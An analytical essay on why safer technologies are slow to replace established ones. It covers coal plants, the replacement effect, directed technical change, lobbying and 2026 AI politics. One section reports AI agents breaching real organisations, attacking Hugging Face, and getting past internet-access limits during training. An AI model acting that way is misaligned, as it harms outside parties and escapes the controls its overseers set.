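Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as infrastructure and list path dependence among its risks. They want developers to assess environmental and social harms before any major expansion. Such assessments would be most useful for power plants and grid connections, which will outlast several generations of chips. They would do little to steer developers towards safer AI, since the same buildings and power lines would serve safer and less safe systems alike.

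### Data centres that keep coal plants open

AI's demand for electricity is already affecting the energy transition. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, when AI would account for around 70 per cent of capacity.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, new data centres push the price of electricity from $45 to $60 per MWh because builders can't add clean plants fast enough. The coal plant now earns $25 above its running cost instead of $10. The carbon charge needed to close it rises from $10 to $25 a tonne, even though clean power is no more expensive to build than before. The effect fades as new plants open, but in parts of the United States developers wait years for a grid connection.

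Some American utilities have delayed coal closures for this kind of reason. Omaha's public utility postponed the end of coal burning at its North Omaha plant from 2023 to 2026 because replacement gas plants were waiting for grid connections and demand was growing, much of it from data centres. In 2025 Georgia Power won approval to keep a coal unit at its Scherer plant open until 2035 instead of closing it by the end of 2028. It expected most of its growth in demand to come from data centres.

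These cases are good evidence that data centres contribute to delays, but not that they are the only cause. New factories also use more power, and the federal government has ordered some coal plants to stay open. National coal emissions also depend on much besides data centres. The Global Carbon Project attributes a jump in American coal emissions in 2025 to expensive gas and cold weather, and projects a fall in 2026, although companies were still building data centres at record speed.

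## Why established firms are slow to build the safer replacement

An established firm may hold back a safer product even with no old equipment to write off, because the new product would take sales from its existing one. Competition from newcomers can make the firm move faster, but can also lead it to buy an invention and shelve it. The companies that build the most capable AI have few older products to protect. Their main difficulty is that a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

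### The replacement effect

Suppose an incumbent earns $6 million a year from its product and could earn $10 million from a new one. It would gain only $4 million by switching, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer that took over the market would gain the whole $10 million. If developing the product cost the equivalent of $5 million a year, the newcomer would go ahead and the incumbent would not.

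The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, worked out this replacement effect by comparing a monopolist with an inventor who licenses an invention to many competing firms. Suppose a product costs $8 to make, nobody will pay $12 for it, and each $1 off that price sells one more unit. Competing firms charge $8. A monopolist charges $10, sells two units and earns $4. Here is what each would gain from a cheaper way of making the product:

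| New cost per unit | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $5 | $8 |
| $2 | $21 | $25 |

When the cost falls to $6, the monopolist lowers its price to $9, sells three units and makes a $9 profit, which is $5 more than before. The inventor collects a $2 royalty on each of the four units that competing firms sell at $8.

The monopolist always gains less than the inventor, but the gap is proportionally smaller for a big invention. The inventor gains 60 per cent more than the monopolist from the small cost cut and only 19 per cent more from the large one. The replacement effect therefore poorly explains why an incumbent would ignore a breakthrough that would multiply its profits.

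Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own industry. He thought a firm that leads because of its last invention but can't keep others out was closer to the competitive case.

### Buying an invention to keep a newcomer out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a newcomer can also invent the new product. Suppose that if the newcomer gets it first, the two firms share the market and earn $3 million each. The incumbent earns $10 million if it gets the product first and $3 million if it doesn't, so it will pay up to $7 million to be first, while the newcomer will pay at most $3 million. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because competition would shrink the industry's total profit from $10 million to $6 million.

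The incumbent may buy the patent without using it. Launching the new product would add $4 million to what the incumbent already earns, so if the launch would cost more than that, it is better off shelving the patent and continuing to sell the old product. The patent is then worth only $3 million to it, the value of keeping the newcomer out.

There is some evidence that companies buy potential competitors to stop their products. In 2021 Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma published a study of more than 16,000 drug projects. Companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had acquired if it overlapped with their own products. The researchers estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample served to stop a future competitor. That share is large enough to matter, but most acquisitions had another purpose.

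Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on firms being unable to sell patents afterwards, as Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research gets the patent first. The incumbent may still acquire the patent, but it has to buy it from the newcomer. Arrow had already explained that such sales are difficult when patents are weak, because a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it and may not need to pay once he has seen it.

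In her 1983 reply, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Jennifer Reinganum dropped the assumption that spending more guarantees success. She found that the incumbent spends less than the newcomer if the innovation is big enough for the winner to take most of the market. Suppose the newcomer has a one in three chance of inventing a product that would take the whole market. If the incumbent would earn $4 million on average by doing nothing, then owning a new product worth $10 million would gain it only $6 million, while the newcomer would gain the full $10 million.

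A leading firm's research spending also depends on how easily a follower can catch up. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, in models without uncertainty even a tiny lead lets the leader shut out its rival. A leader that others could overtake has to keep spending.

### When buyers do not pay for safety

All these results assume that buyers will pay for the improvement. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a case in which a monopolist has more reason to launch a new product than a newcomer that would have to compete with the old product, but only if the new product is of higher quality. Quality here means something customers value, and a product that mainly protects other people may not have it.

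Suppose a safer product costs as much to make as the old one and works as well, but buyers don't care that it is safer. An incumbent with no rivals would earn $6 million from either product, so it gains nothing by switching. If a newcomer brought out the safer product, the two firms would cut prices until each earned, say, $2 million. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $4 million to keep the newcomer out, and would then have no reason to launch the safer product itself.

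| Situation | Worth to the incumbent | Worth to the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers value the new product; the incumbent fears no rival | $4 million | $10 million |
| Buyers value it; the newcomer would share the market | $7 million | $3 million |
| Buyers are indifferent; it costs the same to make | $4 million, to keep the newcomer out | $2 million |
| Buyers are indifferent; it costs more to make | Nothing | Nothing |

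The last row probably describes many safety improvements. A newcomer selling the safer product can't win customers from a cheaper one that seems just as good, so the incumbent faces no threat. As a result, nobody builds the safer product, and breaking up the incumbent wouldn't help.

Charging the incumbent for the harm would change this. If it had to pay $5 million a year for the damage its old product does, and couldn't pass the cost on to customers, its profit would fall from $6 million to $1 million. Switching to a safe product that earned $5 million would then raise its profit by $4 million. Some incumbents have come to support rules against their own products, as DuPont did with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

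### Why researchers improve the technology that is already ahead

Researchers can also neglect a safer technology even when no firm suppresses it. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled scientists who choose in each period whether to improve clean or dirty machines. Improving the more advanced technology pays better because it builds on a higher base. A technology that employs more workers also offers a larger market for better machines. But output from the less advanced technology is scarcer and sells at a higher price, which makes improving it more attractive.

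Which side wins depends on how easily buyers can replace one technology's output with the other's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 3, a 1 per cent fall in the price of clean energy relative to dirty energy raises the ratio of clean to dirty use by 3 per cent. When the elasticity is above 1, research goes to the more advanced technology. If machines receive a third of income, as Acemoglu and colleagues assumed, and scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, then roughly

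return on clean research ÷ return on dirty research = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^(⅔ × (elasticity − 1)).

If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one and the elasticity of substitution between them is 3, clean research pays about 40 per cent as much as dirty research. With an elasticity of 10, it pays less than 2 per cent as much. Easy substitution therefore makes it harder to start research into a lagging clean technology. Once that technology is far enough ahead, the same formula implies that clean research pays more, and the government can stop subsidising it.

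Delay makes the switch more expensive because dirty technology keeps improving. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is 3, and whichever technology scientists work on improves by 10 per cent every five years. If the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one when research switches, the economy needs about 15 years to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in five. If the government waits until the dirty technology is four times as productive, the economy takes about 25 years. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples, a ten-year delay did as much damage as a permanent 8.5 per cent cut in consumption.

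One recommendation is to combine a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax addresses today's pollution. The subsidy is needed because scientists who improve a less advanced technology make later work easier but don't receive the full benefit. A tax alone can address both problems, but it has to be much higher. In one example it had to start 40 times higher, which reduced output in the early years. But the loss from using only a tax was usually smaller than the loss from delay, so a government that can pass a tax but not a subsidy shouldn't wait for both.

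In the model, subsidies have to be permanent when clean research only reduces pollution from existing machines, because every increase in the use of those machines creates more pollution to remove. Most safety work at AI companies is similar, because it involves training, testing and monitoring the systems they already sell. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposed alternative to today's agents, is closer to a replacement. But Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that scientists know a clean technology can be improved, and nobody knows that yet about Scientist AI.

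### What car patents show

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas on 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

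Fuel taxes vary between countries, so the researchers could compare firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. They estimated each firm's exposure to each country's fuel prices from where it had patented before 1986. For a firm with 20 American patents and 10 German ones, they would give American fuel prices twice the weight of German ones, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They then compared changes in each firm's patenting with changes in its fuel price and its stock of earlier patents.

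| A 10 per cent increase in | Change in clean patents | Change in dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +10% | −6% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3% | None detectable |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Clean patents by other firms where its inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Dirty patents by other firms where its inventors work | −1.7% | +1.5% |

Firms mostly kept inventing what they had invented before. But a history of engine patents was also associated with more clean patents, which suggests that engine makers didn't simply avoid clean research.

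The evidence that fuel prices affect clean patents is weaker than the table suggests. Another standard statistical method showed no clear effect. When Aghion and colleagues used only the years from 1991 to 2005, their main method still showed an effect, but neither alternative did. Every method showed a link between a firm's past and future patents in the same technology.

Aghion and colleagues also simulated how long the stock of clean inventions would take to overtake the dirty stock. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, this would not happen until well after 2030. A 40 per cent price rise brought it forward to 2020. The same rise made much less difference when they left out the effect of earlier inventions. Path dependence therefore slows a transition at first, but makes a strong policy more effective once clean research has begun to accumulate.

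Almost all the largest holders of clean patents also held engine patents, so the car makers had the knowledge. Yet the two companies that sold the most battery-electric cars in 2025, BYD and Tesla, were not making cars in 2000. These sales fit the replacement effect better than the patent counts do, although government support for electric cars in China and cheaper batteries also helped the two companies.

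### When a firm misunderstands a new design

A firm may want to build a new product and still fail because it is organised around the old one. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described what they called architectural innovation, which changes how a product's parts work together while leaving most of the parts unchanged. They studied companies that made aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. In early machines the mask touched the wafer. Later machines left a tiny gap between them, which reduced damage but had to be set very precisely.

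Kasper Instruments had about half the market for the early machines in 1973. It added a gap setting to its machine, but the setting didn't work well, and its engineers blamed customers for the problems. When they examined a successful machine from Canon, they concluded that it was a copy of theirs. They recognised the parts but didn't notice that Canon had changed how the parts worked together. Kasper left the business in 1981.

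Henderson and Clark argued that a company's teams, and the information they exchange, come to match the structure of its product. Engineers then stop asking questions that the old design settled. A safer AI might use the same chips and neural networks as today's models but connect them differently. A developer's engineers might dismiss it as a weak version of their own model because it scored badly on tests designed for that model.

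Recent history suggests that AI developers can adapt quickly when a new approach is commercially useful. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Such fast copying also makes it hard for one company to buy a safer method and shelve it.

### AI developers and their rivals

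Frontier developers replace their leading models so quickly that a new model mostly takes sales from one that would soon be outdated anyway. The replacement effect should therefore be small for them, but competition gives them a different reason to avoid delay.

Suppose two developers would each earn $5 billion if neither delayed a release for more safety work. If both delay, each loses $1 billion. If only one delays, it loses $3 billion and its rival gains $2 billion. A developer that delays also avoids incidents that would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

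| | Rival releases on time | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases on time | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Developer delays | $4 billion | $6 billion |

Each AI developer earns more by releasing on time, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both delayed. British match manufacturers were in a similar position before 1908, when they offered to accept a ban on white phosphorus if it applied to all of them.

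Now suppose a serious incident convinces the developers that delay would save them $4 billion instead of $2 billion. A developer that delayed would then earn $6 billion if its rival released on time and $8 billion if the rival also delayed, so each would delay even if the other didn't. But they would still ignore any harm that falls entirely on outsiders.

### What developers did when safety cost them time

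Anthropic's main safety promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

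Anthropic nevertheless stopped some work that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of its other work continued.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, with restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities.

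On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), OpenAI then said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests.

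OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company. It has continued to publish results from an unreleased model, including 722 maths papers on 6 October (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, October 2026). The model may have done that work before the pause, but the papers show that a developer can benefit from a model without selling it.

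### Does competition punish caution?

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest sign that competition affects safety decisions, because it made the company's willingness to pause depend on how far behind its rivals were. But a policy only states what a company says it will do, and Anthropic paused some work six months after weakening this one.

The pauses show that developers will accept some delay, at least after incidents that embarrass them or expose them to legal trouble. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so by then the company was bearing more of the consequences of unsafe behaviour. This fits the second version of the two-developer example, in which an incident makes delay worthwhile even for a company acting alone.

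The shelved release is stronger evidence that firms will bear safety costs, because OpenAI held the model back before customers could use it and while its rivals were bringing out new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. However, OpenAI's decision came shortly after a new incident, so it doesn't show what the company would have done without one.

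It is too early to know how much the delay cost OpenAI. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) appeared the day after the news of the shelved model. OpenAI had been valued at $852 billion in March. Investors may not accept the higher valuation, but the target suggests that OpenAI didn't expect the delay to deter them.

The announced measures were pauses, tighter controls and a cancelled release, none of which committed a developer to a different kind of AI. Each company's willingness to wait also depends on its competitive position, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders when they slowed down. A company that had fallen behind would find the same delay harder to accept, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it is behind.

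## How established industries use political power

An industry that would lose from a safer technology can ask the government for help, such as weaker rules, money for old equipment or a ban on a rival's product. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how well its opponents organise and what politicians stand to lose. In 2026 AI companies, their founders and their investors spent more than $100 million on American elections, some of it to prevent strict AI laws and some to get them passed.

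### Why a few large losers can beat many small gainers

Suppose a pollution rule would cost two companies $50 million each and save a million people $200 each. The rule would save $200 million and cost $100 million, so it is worth having. But either company would come out ahead by spending up to $50 million to stop it. A resident who gives $20 to a campaign for the rule almost certainly won't affect whether it passes, and if it does pass, she gets her $200 whether she gave or not.

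The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965. In *Collective action*, an article for an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) explains that each member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, while in a group of a million he gets a millionth. Large groups therefore organise only if they can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't, which Olson called selective incentives. For example, unions made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives.

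Established groups find it easier to organise politically. Doctors organised before labourers did, and people who would profit from entering a closed industry rarely organise. This is a particular problem for a safer technology, because the companies that would make it may be tiny or not exist yet.

Olson's theory predicts less campaigning on the public's behalf than actually occurs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* points out that the large American environmental groups have annual budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Institute is a think tank that often disagrees with those groups.

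### Why a ruler might refuse a useful technology

Olson explains who lobbies, but not why a government would reject a technology that makes the country richer and gives the state more to tax. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers do this when the technology would make them easier to overthrow. They call this the political replacement effect, after Arrow's similar argument about monopolists.

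In one model, a ruler first decides whether to allow a new technology. Chance then determines how costly it would be to replace him. Citizens see the cost and decide whether to replace him, knowing that a new ruler would allow the technology. Whoever is in power afterwards collects the taxes.

If the ruler allows the technology, output rises, so he has more to tax and citizens have less reason to replace him. But the technology also causes upheaval, perhaps by enriching a rival group or filling new industrial towns with discontented workers, and that makes him easier to remove.

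Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and halves any advantage the ruler has over a challenger. A ruler with no advantage has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if he allows it. If he blocks it, his chance falls to 40 per cent, because citizens can get the extra output by replacing him. Staying in power is worth 100 to him without the technology and 110 with it.

| Ruler's advantage | Chance of staying if he allows it | Chance of staying if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking |
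|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| 60 points | 80% | 100% | 88 | 100 |
| 100 points | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

The ruler with no advantage allows the technology because he will probably lose power if he doesn't. The ruler with an advantage of 100 points allows it because nobody can remove him. The ruler in between blocks it, and would allow it only if it raised output by more than about 17 per cent. With these numbers, rulers block the technology when their advantage is between about 33 and 82 points.

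Citizens would gain enough from new technology to pay the ruler for stepping aside, but he can't make them pay once he has lost power. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore think that losing power matters more than losing money. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation, even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to go on governing. Russia's rulers at first opposed even railways. They changed course after losing the Crimean War, since a country that falls behind its enemies may be invaded. Industrial unrest later contributed to the revolution of 1905. By 1913 British industry produced nearly six times as much per person as Russian industry.

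The history fits the model, but nobody measured how secure these rulers were, and it is easy to call the Tsar "partly secure" after learning what he did. Applying the model to companies also takes care, because a coal company doesn't govern. It may still lose its influence along with its income, and so distrust a promise of compensation. Where courts enforce contracts, the promise can be good enough, as it was when Germany agreed to pay its lignite companies to close.

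A technology whose main benefit is safety has worse prospects. If it doesn't increase output and citizens don't demand it, every ruler in the model who has some advantage but could still lose power will block it.

### How American utilities weakened clean-energy laws

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied a more ordinary kind of blocking in her 2020 book *Short Circuiting Policy*. From the late 1990s, many American states required utilities to get a rising share of their electricity from renewable sources. Stokes examined Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, where such policies stalled or went backwards.

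In 2005 Texas passed a law meant to make it a leader in solar power. According to *Power Plays*, an account of Stokes's book by her university, UC Santa Barbara, the fossil fuel industry made the bill's wording vaguer and then argued that its solar requirement wasn't binding. Solar power took another decade to recover there. Utilities also used the courts. In 1990 Congress called for limits on mercury, which coal plants emit, but legal disputes delayed the rules until 2011.

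In 2019, Ohio's utilities helped pass a law that cut back the state's modest clean-energy standards and made customers pay to keep struggling power plants open. A Columbia University book review (2020) calls this a bailout for coal companies, although most of the money was meant for two nuclear plants. Federal prosecutors charged the Speaker of the Ohio House with taking bribes in connection with the law, and a jury convicted him in 2023. The utility FirstEnergy admitted paying about $60 million to a group he controlled.

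Stokes attributes the timing of these fights to what she calls the "fog of enactment". When a new kind of law passes, neither legislators nor companies know quite what it will do, as legislators told her. Once the first states have tried it, the companies that stand to lose can see how much, and they organise to repeal it there and stop it elsewhere. A clean-energy law is safest if it creates new businesses that will defend it before its opponents organise.

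The Breakthrough Institute praises this research but objects that the sides are not always so clear. Some utilities have supported clean-energy standards because the standards helped their nuclear plants. Another of Stokes's cases is net metering, which pays households for rooftop solar power at the full retail price. Utilities opposed it, but so did some advocates for poorer customers, who end up paying more of the grid's costs.

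Joshua Basseches's 2026 book *Owning the Green Grid* offers a reason why utilities' positions on clean energy differed between states. In Inside Climate News' *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America’s Clean Energy Transition*, he says utilities behaved like fossil fuel companies where they owned expensive power plants, but were key supporters of renewable energy laws in some other states. Texas passed its first such law in 1999 while splitting its electricity companies into separate businesses for generation, transmission and sales. Basseches thinks the law was possible because the split broke up the industry's common interest.

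That fits the economics of old power plants, since an owner with money invested in one has more to lose. It also suggests that governments can weaken opposition by changing what companies own. Stokes shows convincingly how utilities rolled back laws in four states, but she chose those states because their laws had stalled, so her cases can't show how often utilities succeed. About 30 states still have these standards, and Texas now leads the country in wind and solar capacity.

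### Carbon interests in both parties

Voting out the party that protects an industry may not help if the other party protects it too. Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist who compared climate politics in Norway, the United States and Australia, argues that polluting industries usually have protection from both sides. Their owners influence right-wing parties, and unions of coal, oil and factory workers influence left-wing ones. In his summary for a webinar at ISEP, an energy policy institute, he calls this the "double representation" of carbon polluters and the most important feature of climate politics in rich countries.

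Climate policy also divides both labor and business. A teachers' union and a miners' union may disagree about it, as may a software company and a steel company. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* describes Mildenberger's argument that the remaining coalitions are too weak to pass much. This benefits polluters most because they only need policy to stay as it is.

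In June 2009, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, with 44 Democrats voting against their party's plan. The Senate never voted on it. *Who Governs Climate Change?* compares the House votes with records of which businesses operated in each district. Members were less likely to support the bill if their district had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely if it had more clean-technology firms. Because local businesses might simply have reflected local opinion, the paper also uses the boom in shale drilling, which depended largely on geology, and finds the same pattern. Conservative members responded more strongly to local firms, though active public opinion could reduce the effect.

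### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Local economic benefits did not stop Congress from cutting the clean-energy tax credits it had expanded in 2022. Most of the new factories and solar farms were in districts that Republicans represented, and 21 House Republicans signed a letter in March 2025 asking their leaders to keep the credits. Almost all of the 21 then voted for the bill that cut the credits.

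President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. The $7,500 credit for buying an electric car ended that September. Wind and solar projects could claim a credit only if they began construction by July 2026 or were running by the end of 2027. The law kept credits for nuclear power and batteries for longer, and added one for coal used in making steel. Cutting the energy credits saves the government roughly $500 billion over ten years. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that the law would reduce new clean power capacity by more than half through 2035 and add about $80 to $190 to the average household's yearly energy bill by that year.

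Supporters of cutting wind and solar subsidies had a reasonable argument, but it doesn't explain the new credit for coal. They argued that wind and solar had become some of the cheapest sources of power, and that a mature industry shouldn't need taxpayers' money.

The administration also ordered old coal plants to stay open. In May 2025, about a week before the Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy used emergency powers to order it to keep running for 90 days, and then renewed the order. The owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September, or about $600,000 a day. Regulators spread the cost among electricity customers across much of the Midwest. Similar orders followed for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado, including one Colorado unit that was broken at the time. Grid Strategies, a consultancy working for environmental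 groups, estimated that extending the orders to every large fossil fuel plant due to retire by the end of 2028 would cost about $3 billion a year.

The Department said that the plants were needed to prevent blackouts, a plausible worry when data centres are increasing demand. But Consumers Energy, which owned Campbell, was ready to close it when the government intervened. The company had already arranged replacement power and had not asked to keep the plant open. Lobbying by plant owners therefore can't explain the order. The administration's alliance with coal mining and with voters who value it is a better explanation.

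### Edison and alternating current

Companies can also use concern about safety to block a competitor. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison's company supplied direct current at low voltage, which could travel only about a mile before losing too much power. Its rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which a transformer can raise to a high voltage to travel long distances and then lower for use at home.

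Companies in American cities strung high-voltage wires overhead with poor insulation, often tangled with telegraph and telephone lines, and the wires were killing people. After a series of deaths in New York, the city had many of the wires taken down and went without most of its electric street lighting for a time. Edison wrote in 1889 that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether, calling such currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous".

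High-voltage wires were dangerous, and Edison's low-voltage system was safer in some respects. But Edison also objected to burying the high-voltage wires. He claimed that this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, although his own company's mains already ran underground. His objection suggests a commercial motive, because making alternating current safer would not have helped his sales.

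Gas companies also encouraged fear of electricity, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths. Neither campaign worked for long. Alternating current was too useful to suppress, and in 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor that sold it.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

Some critics accuse today's leading AI companies of using Edison's method. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators come to favor the regulated industry, or part of it, over the public.

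In 1971 the economist George Stigler popularised the idea that industries usually get regulation for their own benefit. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where lorries competed more directly with railways, even though states justified them as protection for roads.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies Stigler's and Olson's arguments to AI. A few large technology companies have a large stake in the details of AI rules, while each member of the public has a small one, so the companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. The rules may then keep newcomers out. If complying costs $5 million a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 25 per cent for one with $20 million.

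Legislators can avoid this by exempting small firms. The heaviest duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic supported the law even though the law covers it. This counts against the simple version of Sacks's charge, but a company may still accept a rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more.

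A company that sincerely fears a danger should accept remedies, such as safety research that everyone can use, that reduce the danger even if they don't hurt its rivals. Edison's objection to buried wires suggests that this is a better test of sincerity than whether the company would profit from a rule.

### The industry's case for one national rulebook

Many AI companies and investors want Congress to pass a single national law that overrides state AI laws, an approach known as federal pre-emption. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

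There are good arguments for a single national law. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules across the country, and Californians would in effect be making policy for Texans. Differing state laws are also hardest on start-ups, which have the fewest lawyers to sort them out. And leaving safety to the states can fail, as it did with phosphorus matches. Each state feared that regulating them would drive away its factories, until Congress taxed the matches nationwide.

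Dickinson also argues for restraint because early rules can lock in early designs. An AI system that worked differently from today's models might not fit rules written for them, just as unusual reactors have fit poorly under rules written for light-water reactors. He would rather rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which already apply to AI. But his argument applies to a detailed national rulebook as well as to state ones. Lawsuits also protect poorly against harms that victims can't trace, or that cost more than the company is worth.

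The demand for a single rulebook is easier to defend than the demand for a light one. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, or it could replace state laws with equally strong federal ones. If it cancels state laws before writing federal rules, companies will face the same rules nationwide only because hardly any rules apply to them. The argument about China depends on how much the rules slow developers down. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which costs very little compared with training a leading model.

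### Who paid for the 2026 election campaigns

Two networks of super PACs fought over these questions in 2026. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Donors had given it $125 million by September, according to Federal Election Commission filings reviewed by Scripps News (2026). In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million.

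Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News reported that Public First Action, part of this network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Such a restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work leaves it free to raise election money from other donors.

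The spending and results in this table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026):

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
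| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

A tracker that Stan cites gives a lower total of $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate seats. Both sides also spent money on state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

The most expensive race was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Bores lost, even though his supporters in Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally in the seat.

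The victory hurt the super PAC's funding. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

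In the largest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

### What became of the laws

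The AI industry has had little success so far in getting the federal government to pre-empt state AI laws. The 2025 bill that cut the clean-energy credits originally barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress had still not overridden the states by the November 2026 elections.

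Companies did better at weakening state bills before they became law. California's governor vetoed Wiener's strict bill in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it, then signed a milder one in 2025. New York's governor cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News (*NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026). Lobbying may not have been decisive in either state. California's governor argued that the first bill regulated models by their size, regardless of how people used them.

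The European Union has postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but some will now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay, but the technical standards companies needed to comply also weren't ready. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in 2025.

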